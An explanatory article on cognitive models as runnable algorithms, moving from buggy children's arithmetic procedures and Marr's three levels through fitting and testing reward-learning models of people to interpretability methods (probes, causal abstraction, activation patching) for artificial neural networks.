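# Cognitive models as computational algorithms, and why they are hard to build for artificial neural networks

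## What a cognitive model is

A cognitive model is a description of a mental process, such as adding two numbers or recalling a list of words, that is precise enough to run as a computer program. It specifies what information the process represents, which steps transform that information, and what behaviour results. Psychologists have built such models of people for decades. Researchers now want similar models of artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image recognition, but so far they have them mainly for small networks and narrow tasks.

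School arithmetic gives a clear example. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) presents five additions from one student's work as a puzzle for readers.

| Sum | Student's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 41 + 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 328 + 917 | 1345 | 1245 |
| 989 + 52 | 1141 | 1041 |
| 66 + 887 | 1053 | 953 |
| 216 + 13 | 229 | 229 |

A teacher could describe this table without explaining it: two out of five correct, say, or every wrong answer exactly 100 too high. Brown and colleagues offer a procedure instead. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

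1. Start at the rightmost column with an empty carry counter.
2. Add the digits in the column, plus whatever is on the counter.
3. Write down the units digit of the result. If the result is ten or more, put one more on the counter. (In the last column, write the whole result.)
4. Move one column to the left and go back to step 2.

The student does ordinary column addition but never clears the carry counter after using it. In 328 + 917, the units make 15, so the student writes 5 and carries 1. The tens make 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The student then adds the same carry again in the hundreds, getting 3 + 9 + 1 = 13 instead of 12. The same steps produce the two correct answers, because 41 + 9 has no column left after the carry is used and 216 + 13 has no carry. Brown and colleagues do not find the mistake absurd, because a child who counts carries on the fingers may forget to bend them back.

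Adding is a cognitive process, an activity in which a mind takes in information, transforms it and produces behaviour. The digits and raised fingers are representations, things that stand for something else, here numbers. The four steps form an algorithm, a finite set of steps that turns inputs into outputs using specified representations and that different physical systems can carry out. The representations and the algorithm together make a cognitive model of this student. Anyone can run the model on a sum the student has never seen to predict the student's answer. For two further problems in the puzzle, it predicts 1361 and 700.

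For much of the school year, another student's teacher had believed that the student's arithmetic was random. Brown and colleagues found that when a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the units digit. In a word problem that required 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he also had trouble with word problems. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing 4 for 8 × 6 = 48. One faulty step shared by the two skills explains errors in both, but his multiplication had other faults too. The worst was that he worked column by column, as if he were adding. He got 17 + 8 right, and Brown and colleagues suspect that he used a different procedure for easy sums, possibly counting up on his fingers. In 1980, Brown and Van Lehn's *Repair Theory* reported that their group's diagnostic programs had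 analysed the work of thousands of students and helped to build a catalogue of precisely defined subtraction errors.

Many details of a program are not claims about the student. Brown and colleagues wrote theirs in the programming language LISP, and a computer necessarily looks up 8 + 7 differently from a child. They count only features such as which procedures call which others, and what each one returns, as part of the model. The model's errors can come only from steps it includes. If it does not include copying out the problem, it cannot reproduce the errors of a student who writes 9s and later misreads them as 7s.

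Psychologists also use the term "cognitive model" for box-and-arrow diagrams, which are vaguer. The best known is the memory model that Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published in 1968, which has boxes for a sensory register, a short-term store and a long-term store, and arrows showing where information goes. The diagram alone is not enough to calculate how many words a person will recall from a list of fifteen. The model can't be run until someone adds rules for what enters each store and what drops out.

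A curve fitted to data has the opposite defect. It predicts but has no steps. Brown and colleagues call such models parametric, and acknowledge that a few numbers estimated from a student's performance are often enough for a self-paced course. For example, the rule "add 100 to the true answer if there is a carry and one of the numbers has three or more digits" fits all five sums in the table. But for 1328 + 2917, the rule gives 4345 and the procedure gives 5345, because the uncleared counter adds one too many to both the hundreds and the thousands. Runnable models usually have numbers estimated from data too, but they also have steps that the person could be following.

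### Marr's three levels

Cognitive science has a standard vocabulary for separating what a system does from how it does it. It comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained it in *Vision* (1982) using the example of a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, one asks what problem the register solves and why it solves that problem. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. On Marr's account, these conditions make addition the right operation, however anyone writes the numbers. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) write in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators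 have dealt only with the "what" and left out the "why", which comes from the surroundings in which the mechanism has to work. They add that a mechanism may fail to perform the computation its surroundings require, as the student with the stuck carry does.

The algorithmic level concerns the representations and the steps that operate on them. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some information explicit and the rest harder to see. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The choice of representation therefore limits the choice of algorithm but does not determine it. Brown and colleagues describe a second way of adding decimal numbers, which works from left to right, writes any carries below the answer and adds them in a second pass. Both methods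 give the same sums when done correctly.

The implementation level concerns the parts that carry out the steps, such as gears, transistors or nerve cells. Marr notes that a child who adds from right to left and carries digits may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, with quite different hardware. He also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

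The levels constrain one another only loosely, so two systems can agree at one level and differ at the next. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a large AI model used to study people may solve the same task as a person but with different representations and search strategies. Correct answers are poor evidence for telling algorithms apart, and errors are better evidence because, as Marr puts it, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Marr had applied this to his own work. Evidence from perception experiments persuaded him and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, so they replaced it but kept the computational theory.

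The same formula can be used at different levels. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of Bayes' rule, the equation for revising a belief in light of evidence. A psychologist may use it to define the best possible answer to a problem, which is a computational-level claim, or may propose that people actually weigh hypotheses against one another as the equation prescribes, which is an algorithmic-level claim.

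### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a large calculation organised into units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight and adds up the products. With inputs of 0.5 and −1 and weights of 2 and 0.3, the total is 0.7. The unit then applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero, and the result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

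A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It starts with random values, feeds in an example and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over an enormous number of examples.

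A language model is a network of this kind that predicts text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the stages in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments; "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a series of layers then adjusts each vector based on the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may at first carry meanings related to both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. The last step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Further training makes the model follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

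### Why the full record is not a model

A researcher who has a neural network can read every weight, compute every activation and repeat any run exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that people understand this code well enough to teach it to students. Yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to explain how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog.

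Suppose a network receives 328 + 917 and answers 1245. We could print a trace of every multiplication and addition it performed, from the input to the last digit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the "straightforward explanation". They point out that it is always available and always correct, since it amounts to a formal proof that this network gives this output for this input. But they think it is usually a bad explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Nothing in the trace is labelled as a carry or a column, and a different sum would produce a new trace, which we could only learn by running the network again.

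Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, regard it as a trivial use of Marr's scheme to call a network's forward pass its algorithm and its vectors its representations, because this leaves out what the vectors stand for and what the arithmetic accomplishes with them. The trace belongs to the implementation level. Bechtel and Shagrir make a related point about mechanisms in general. Without patterns of organisation that produce the same result in machines made of different parts, an investigator could do no more than simulate each machine in full. The carrying procedure is such a pattern, since a child and a cash register can both use it, whereas the trace describes one network on one input. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) sets a modest minimum for a better account, which is that it be more compressed than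 a list of all the weights and activity values. The paper considers it reasonable to expect such a description, but does not guarantee that it will be satisfying.

Gradient descent cannot fill the gap either, because it is the algorithm that produces the network rather than the one the trained network carries out. Davies and Khakzar make this criticism of earlier attempts to apply Marr's levels to machine learning. One such attempt took a network that learns to choose actions for reward and placed the learning procedure at the algorithmic level, which leaves open what the trained network represents and what steps it takes to choose an action. Much the same gradient descent produces networks that sort photographs and networks that complete sentences, so it can hardly explain how either one works.

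*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a claim about a language model at each of Marr's levels. At the computational level, the claim is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, it is that the model first finds the subject, then determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb form. This second claim is a small cognitive model. At the implementation level, the claim is that a particular set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

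A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for a property of the input or the task, for example that the units column of a sum has produced a carry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, require more than a correlation with the property to call such a pattern a representation. The network must also use the pattern, so that removing it makes the answers worse, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. If researchers copy it from a sum with a carry into a sum without one, the network should tend to answer as if there were a carry.

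Removing and copying are interventions, which are deliberate changes that researchers make to an internal state to see the effects. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) lists the usual kinds, including altering weights, freezing activations and switching off components. Researchers also use interventions as the main test of whether a network runs a proposed algorithm, and they formalise this test as causal abstraction.

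A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular operation or behaviour, such as working out the carry in addition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the smallest such part and interpreting its algorithm as separate phases of the work. A researcher could know exactly which weights the network uses to add 328 and 917 and still not know whether it carries from right to left or uses a method that isn't taught in school.

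## How cognitive models of people are built and tested

Psychologists often study learning with a task called the two-armed bandit, named after an old nickname for slot machines. A volunteer chooses between machines A and B several hundred times. Each choice wins a point or nothing, and the volunteer has to learn from experience which machine gives points more often. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses this task to explain how to build and test a model. Its version has 1,000 choices, and the machines give a point with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

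A widely used model of this task keeps one number per machine, the value Q, which estimates what the machine will pay. After each choice, the value of the chosen machine changes by this rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, positive when the reward is greater than the machine's value Q and negative when it is less. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error added to Q. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule in 1972 to explain learning in animals.

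A second rule turns the two values into a choice:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

P(A) is the probability of choosing A, and β sets how strongly the values affect the choice. The model chooses at random if β is 0 and almost always chooses the machine with the higher value if β is very large.

In this example, both values start at 0.5, with α = 0.2 and β = 5. The volunteer chooses A and wins. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and α times this error is 0.1, so Q_A rises to 0.6. The volunteer chooses A again and wins nothing. The error is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, so Q_A falls by 0.12 to 0.48.

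| | Q_A | Q_B | P(A) on the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| After choosing A and winning | 0.6 | 0.5 | about 0.62 |
| After choosing A and losing | 0.48 | 0.5 | about 0.48 |

The loss lowered the value by more than the win had raised it, because the value was higher when the loss came. Anyone who proposes this model of a person is claiming that the person keeps something like these two values and adjusts them by something like this rule, but not that the person does decimal arithmetic.

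### Fitting the numbers

Researchers can't observe α or β directly, so they estimate them from the person's choices. They usually use maximum likelihood, which means finding the values of α and β that make those choices most probable.

Suppose the volunteer's third choice is B. With α = 0.2 and β = 5, the model gives the three choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.622 and 0.525. Their product, the likelihood, is about 0.16. With α = 0.6 and the same β, the values change more after each outcome, so the probabilities become 0.5, 0.818 and 0.711, and the likelihood is about 0.29. The higher learning rate fits these three choices better.

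Three choices are too few to estimate α and β, though. The best fit would be α = 1 with β as large as the program allows, because someone who always repeats a win and always abandons a loss would choose A, A, B. A larger β can also offset a smaller α. After the first win, α = 0.5 with β = 2 gives the same 0.62 probability of choosing A as α = 0.2 with β = 5. After the loss, the probabilities are 0.44 and 0.48, a difference that takes many choices to detect.

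With hundreds of choices, the product of the probabilities becomes so small that a computer may round it to zero, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. They usually search by improving a starting guess step by step, and can get stuck on a result that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Wilson and Collins recommend starting from many random points and keeping the best result.

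### Comparing rival models

A good fit means little until other models have had a chance to do better. Wilson and Collins consider five for the bandit task.

| Model | How it chooses | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random responding | At random, perhaps favouring one machine | 1 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Usually repeats a win and abandons a loss | 1 |
| Reward learning | By the two rules above | 2 |
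| Choice habit | Tends to repeat recent choices, whatever they paid | 2 |
| Reward learning plus habit | By both values and habit | 4 |

The raw likelihood tends to be higher for models with more parameters, because they can also fit noise in the data. In the extreme case, a model with one parameter for every choice, set to whatever the person did, would fit the data perfectly but couldn't predict any new choices.

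One remedy is to fit the models on some of the data and score them on the rest. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) left out one person at a time, fitted each model to the others in the same group, and measured how well it predicted that person's choices. Another remedy is to penalize complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is −2 times the log-likelihood plus k ln(T), where k is the number of parameters and T the number of choices. The model with the lowest score is preferred. With 1,000 choices, an extra parameter adds 6.9 to the penalty, so it lowers the score only if it makes the data at least 32 times as probable.

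Simple models often survive such comparisons. In *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior*, the Rescorla-Wagner rule beat two variants of a more elaborate model on both versions of the task. But a comparison can only rank the models researchers thought to include. Wilson and Collins call this limitation the elephant in the room, since there are infinitely many other models.

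### Trying the method on simulated people

Before trusting any of these results, a careful modeller tests whether the fitting method can recover known parameter values, a check called parameter recovery. The modeller picks values for α and β, simulates the model on the bandit task, and fits the model to the simulated choices. If the fitted values are far from the chosen ones, either the program has a bug or the experiment is too weak to measure them.

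Wilson and Collins ran this test 1,000 times. Agreement between the true and estimated values was fairly good overall, but β was recovered best when it was between 1 and 10. Once β is very large, raising it further hardly changes the choices. They also simulated players with a preference for the left-hand machine. When the fitted model had no term for this preference, its estimates of α and β were worse, even though the preference had nothing to do with learning. The test can also give good results for larger models. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* simulated 200 players making 200 choices each and recovered all seven parameters well.

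Model recovery applies the same idea to model comparison. The modeller generates data from each of the rival models, fits all of them to every data set, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that generated the data. In one of Wilson and Collins' tests, many of the simulated players chose rather erratically. Random responding was always selected for its own data, but the four-parameter model was selected for only 30% of the data sets it had generated. When the four-parameter model was selected, there was a 97% chance that it had generated the data. When random responding was selected, the chance was only 54%, because erratic learners look much like people who aren't learning. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated players less erratic, the models became much easier to tell apart.

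The model that fits the data best must also behave like the people it is supposed to describe. Wilson and Collins retell an example in which the better of two machines becomes the worse one partway through the game. The choice-habit model fitted the data better than win-stay-lose-shift because learners often repeat their choices. But when the researchers had the model play the game on its own, it never switched to the newly better machine, because it ignores reward.

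The reward-learning model has failed in a similar way. Dezfouli and colleagues gave 101 people, about two-thirds of them with depression or bipolar disorder, two buttons that occasionally produced a chocolate or a cracker. The better button delivered a snack at most a quarter of the time. When the model was fitted to people's choices and then simulated on the task, it came to favor the better button, as the people did. But healthy and depressed participants were less likely to press a button again just after it had produced a snack, whereas the model was more likely to. No values of α and β can fix this, because a reward always raises the value of the chosen button in the model. *Anterior insular cortex glutamate-glutamine (Glx) levels predict general psychopathology* describes a different two-option task, in which 52 people did repeat a choice more often after a win than after a loss (84.5%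 against 79.3% when playing for gains). The same rule can therefore predict the direction of a reward's effect correctly in one version of a task and incorrectly in another.

Dezfouli and colleagues' model got the direction right once they gave each button several values with different learning rates. They point out that it is unclear when to stop making such repairs, because whatever a model fails to predict could come from a missing step or from randomness in people's choices. A recurrent neural network they trained on the choices predicted them even better than the repaired model did.

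### Weak and strong equivalence

A model that passes all these tests may still work differently from the person. For example, the person might remember every outcome machine A has produced instead of keeping a running value for it. Before each choice, they would work out a weighted average in which the latest outcome has weight α, each earlier outcome has 1 − α times the weight of the one after it, and the starting value of 0.5 gets the remaining weight. After the win and the loss in the example, the calculation is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48, exactly the Q_A in the table. One procedure stores a single number per machine and the other stores a growing list, but they give the same value after any sequence of wins and losses, so no number of choices could distinguish them.

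Two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs are weakly equivalent. Strong equivalence, as Buller defines it in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, also requires a one-to-one match between the intermediate states of the two procedures, such that whenever one procedure goes from one state to another, the other goes between the matching states. The distinction is usually associated with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, but it is older. Rosenberg and Mackintosh credited it to the philosopher Jerry Fodor in the title of their 1973 paper, *On Fodor's Distinction Between Strong and Weak Equivalence in Machine Simulation*.

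Buller discusses two imaginary computer programs that always give the same answer, although one finishes by adding n and the other by adding 2n − n. The philosopher Owen Flanagan would accept either as an explanation of the computer's behaviour, but Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about which states the computer goes through. Buller's objection seems right for psychology, because forgetting an early win should change the choices of someone who relies on a list but not of someone who keeps a running value. Fitting a process model to behaviour is therefore not, on its own, strong evidence for any cognitive process, as Gamboa argues in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*.

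In "Constraining Functional Architecture", a chapter of *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn argues that every algorithm relies on a given set of basic operations, which he calls the functional architecture. He requires a strongly equivalent model to use the mind's basic operations, but a programmer's computer offers a different set, chosen for engineering reasons. He gives no complete test for whether an operation is basic. Evidence of a thought-like state partway through an operation shows that it isn't basic, but failing to find such a state doesn't prove that the operation is basic, since a better experiment might find one.

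### Evidence about the steps

Response times are the classic source of such evidence. In an experiment Saul Sternberg published in 1966, which Buller describes, people saw between one and six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and had to judge whether it had been on the list. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, which suggests that they search the list in memory digit by digit. Digits near the start of the list did not get faster answers, as they would if people stopped searching once they found the digit, so Sternberg concluded that people search the whole list every time. However, the psychologist James Townsend later proved that some searches that check all the digits at once would produce the same response times.

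The bandit model makes no prediction of this kind, because neither of its rules includes time. *Place of Time in Cognition* (2020) observes that many models of memory and categorisation also have no parameter for time. Even when a model has a definite number of steps, predicting times requires an assumption about how long each step takes. Buller points out that the same procedure can run at different speeds on different physical systems. He argues that psychologists can use times to choose between models only if each type of step corresponds to a particular type of brain process, so they cannot ignore the brain when choosing an algorithm.

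Errors can show how a person solves a problem without any timing data. The student who never cleared the carry counter revealed the missing step through his wrong answers, and Pylyshyn cites related work on children's subtraction as a case where wrong answers alone revealed detailed steps. Buller replies that errors are also outputs, so two weakly equivalent models make the same errors and can't be distinguished by them. That is correct, but few rival models are equivalent on every possible input. More often they agree on the problems tried so far, and researchers have to find one on which they differ.

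Changing the task is another way to find one. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, imagines a box that sends English in Morse code as electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, but the order is reversed after one particular pattern, because of the spelling rule "i before e except after c". It would be easy to write a program that follows the same ordering, but we would learn nothing from it about how the box is built. If the box sent French instead, this regularity would disappear.

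Pylyshyn applied the same reasoning to a well-known experiment by Steven Kosslyn. People memorised a map, pictured it while focusing on one place, and pressed a button when they could "see" another. They took longer when the places were farther apart. Many researchers concluded that mental images have something like real distances in them. Pylyshyn's group had people imagine a light going off in one place and coming on in another, and the effect of distance disappeared. A model with distance built into its mental images would fit Kosslyn's results but fail on Pylyshyn's, so the new task tested an assumption that the original data could not.

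Researchers have also asked people to think aloud as they work, though people often report their own thinking wrongly.

Brain recordings can sometimes distinguish between cognitive models that fit people's choices equally well. Psychologists have argued for decades about how people learn to sort objects into categories. In exemplar models, people store individual examples and compare new objects with them, while in prototype models they store a summary of each category. Both fit people's choices very well in a standard experiment of this kind. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, describes how he, Michael Mack and Alison Preston used brain scans to choose between the two models. They ran both models through the experiment, recorded how each model's internal state changed, and tested which model's changes they could predict better from the brain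 activity. They could predict the exemplar model's changes better, which favours that model but does not prove that people store examples, since a third model might match the scans better still.

Researchers can also use a model to study the brain. After fitting it to a person's choices, they can calculate its hidden quantities for every trial and look for brain activity that rises and falls with them. Love reports a study in which people learned a rule that had exceptions. A simple comparison of brain activity for exceptions and ordinary items found no significant difference. But activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, followed a model's trial-by-trial estimates of each item's familiarity and the size of each error. Such a correlation suggests that the region does something similar to the model, but it does not show that the person's choices depend on that region.

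### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

In the two trials above, the hidden quantity would be the prediction error, which was +0.5 after the win and −0.6 after the loss. The best-known success of this approach is finding a signal like this in the brain.

The algorithm behind it, temporal-difference learning, came from artificial intelligence. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s to let machines learn from rewards that arrive late, and they drew partly on theories of animal learning such as Rescorla and Wagner's. Instead of waiting for the reward, the algorithm updates its prediction at every moment, using the error

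δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the total reward predicted from a given moment on, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If nothing follows the current moment, V(next) is zero and the error is r − V, as in the bandit model.

This extra term let the algorithm account for behaviour that the 1972 rule could not. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then comes before the light without any food, the animal can start responding to the tone. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, the tone gains no value because no reward follows it. In temporal-difference learning, the light's value alone produces a positive error, which raises the tone's value.

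Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and shortly after it does, an animal gets a drop of juice, a reward of 1. With γ = 1, the errors are as follows.

| Situation | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice arrives | +1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release dopamine, in monkeys doing tasks much like this one. The cells fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned the signal, they fired at the signal instead and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in 1996 that these cells broadcast a temporal-difference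 error. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, describes how the recorded firing matches that error.

A later experiment tested whether dopamine firing causes learning, rather than only correlating with it. Normally, if a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar, it learns little about a light added to the tone, because the sugar is no surprise and the error is near zero. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons through an optical fibre as the expected sugar arrived, and the rats then learned about the added signal, as the algorithm predicts if the firing acts as an error. The theory is still disputed, and in 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported experiments in mice in which dopamine release better fitted a different rule, one that works backwards from a reward to its likely causes.

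Several things made this success possible. The tasks were simple, with only a signal, a reward, and a few ways of changing either. The algorithm had few variables, and one of them, the error, had a distinctive pattern over time that researchers could look for in a single type of cell. Researchers also already had the algorithm, so they only had to recognise it in the recordings, which was much easier than extracting it from them would have been.

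Psychologists have often borrowed their theories from other fields. Wilson and Collins advise modellers to search artificial intelligence, computer science and applied mathematics for algorithms that solve similar problems. In 1991, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that researchers tend to turn their own tools into theories of the mind, as they did with statistical tests and computers. Borrowing gives modellers precise candidate theories, but limits them to what engineers and statisticians have invented. Those fields had several algorithms suitable for choosing between two slot machines, but no comparable procedure for understanding a joke.

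## When a neural network counts as running an algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction uses interventions to define when a network runs a given algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the theory with hierarchical equality, a task psychologists use to test abstract thinking in infants and animals.

The task shows two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. The answer is yes for two triangles and two squares, since both pairs match. It is also yes for a triangle with a square and a circle with a star, since neither pair matches. It is no for two triangles and a circle with a star. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it in experiments. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

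1. Check whether the first two objects are the same.
2. Check whether the last two objects are the same.
3. Answer yes if both checks gave the same result, and no otherwise.

Correct answers don't show that a system follows these steps. If there are only two kinds of object, a lookup table with 16 entries would give the same answers. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a less obvious alternative, a circuit that computes the answer from all four objects in a single step. The circuit also records whether the first two objects are the same, but never uses this record. The circuit and the three-step algorithm are weakly equivalent, so we can only distinguish them by examining how they work internally.

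### What probes can and can't show

A common way to study a network's activations is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts some property of the input from them. Davies and Khakzar give the example of a probe that uses a language model's activations for each word of a sentence to predict whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the activations carry information about parts of speech. But a probe on the circuit above would predict with perfect accuracy whether the first two objects are the same, even though the circuit doesn't use that information.

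A flexible probe can also learn the task itself, whatever the network represents. Davies and Khakzar compare this to captioning systems in which a language model learns to describe pictures from the activations of a fixed image network. The language model acts as a very large probe, and its captions don't show that the image network can write. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which take only a weighted sum of the activations, although these may miss properties that the network encodes in a more complicated way. Researchers also use control tasks, in which they give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). A probe that does well on random labels can memorise words, so its success on real labels is weaker evidence of what the network represents.

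To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by erasing the direction in activation space that the probe reads and measuring whether the network gets worse at its task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) did this with networks trained on strings of nested brackets. Probes could read depth, distance, and the last unclosed bracket. Erasing depth and distance had almost no effect. For the last unclosed bracket, the researchers instead blocked the link through which the network retrieves it, and performance collapsed.

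Probes can also miss activations that affect a network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could read the count only weakly from the activations at the objects' positions, yet changing those activations affected the answer. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count at the same positions, but changing the activations there had no effect.

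The probe's weights also don't reliably show which features the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that classifies statements as true or false and broke its direction down into simpler features. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to respond in the same way to matching interventions. Researchers first describe both as causal models. A causal model has variables, the possible values of each variable, and a mechanism for each one, which is a function that computes its value from other variables. The three-step algorithm has seven variables: the objects A₁ to A₄, the results of the two checks, B₁ and B₂, and the answer C. The mechanism of B₁ gives 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same and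 0 if they differ. In a network, the variables are the activations, and the mechanisms are the calculations that produce them.

An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms, usually with a constant. For example, a researcher can hold B₂ at 1 whatever the last two objects are. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the definition covers ordinary runs. The condition is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

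- L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model, here the algorithm.
- i is an intervention on the network, and L_i is the network with that intervention in force.
- Run gives the values of all the variables once a model has finished its calculation.
- τ (tau) translates a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. It might translate a certain pattern of activations as B₁ = 1.
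- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. It might translate "set these two units to 0" as "set B₁ to 1".

On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. If the two sides are equal for every intervention that ω translates, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

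Many states of the network can correspond to one state of the algorithm, so this is looser than the one-to-one match in Buller's definition of strong equivalence. But the match has to hold under interventions as well as in ordinary runs. The circuit with the unused record fails if τ translates the record as B₁, because changing B₁ in the algorithm always changes the answer, while changing the record never does.

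### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network that passes. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Let the inputs x₁ to x₄ be 0 for one kind of object and 1 for the other. The first hidden layer computes differences within each pair:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

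If the first two objects are the same, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. The sum h₁ + h₂, which we can call d, is therefore 0 for a matching first pair and 1 for a mismatched one. The sum h₃ + h₄, or e, does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes four numbers from these sums:

g₁ = max(0, d − e), g₂ = max(0, e − d), g₃ = d, g₄ = e

The output is y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄), and the network's answer is yes if y is 0 and no if it is greater.

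If both pairs match, every term is 0 and the answer is yes. If only one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is no. If neither pair matches, the sum is −1.98, which the last step turns into 0, so the answer is yes. The minus signs are needed because with weights of +0.99, y would be 1.98 when neither pair matches, and the network would wrongly answer no. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a larger version of the network in which these terms are also negative.

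The network needs the last two terms only when inputs can take values other than 0 and 1. For example, if the first pair is coded 0 and 2 and the second 0 and 1, then d is 2 and e is 1. Without the two terms, y would be 1 and the network would output "no", although both pairs are mismatched.

The map τ lets us compare the network with the algorithm. It converts h₁ and h₂ together into B₁, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. It converts h₃ and h₄ into B₂ in the same way, and y into C. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

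The standard test is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and copy some of the activations into a run on another input, the base. They then let the base run finish. The table shows an ordinary run on each input, then a run on the base with h₁ and h₂ copied from the source.

| | Base: 1, 1, 1, 0 | Source: 0, 1, 1, 1 | Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source |
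|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| h₃, h₄ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | no | yes |
| B₁, B₂ in the algorithm | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | no | no | yes |

Each input produces a no on its own, but the combination produces a yes, as the algorithm predicts. This would be hard to explain if h₁ and h₂ held anything other than the result of the first check.

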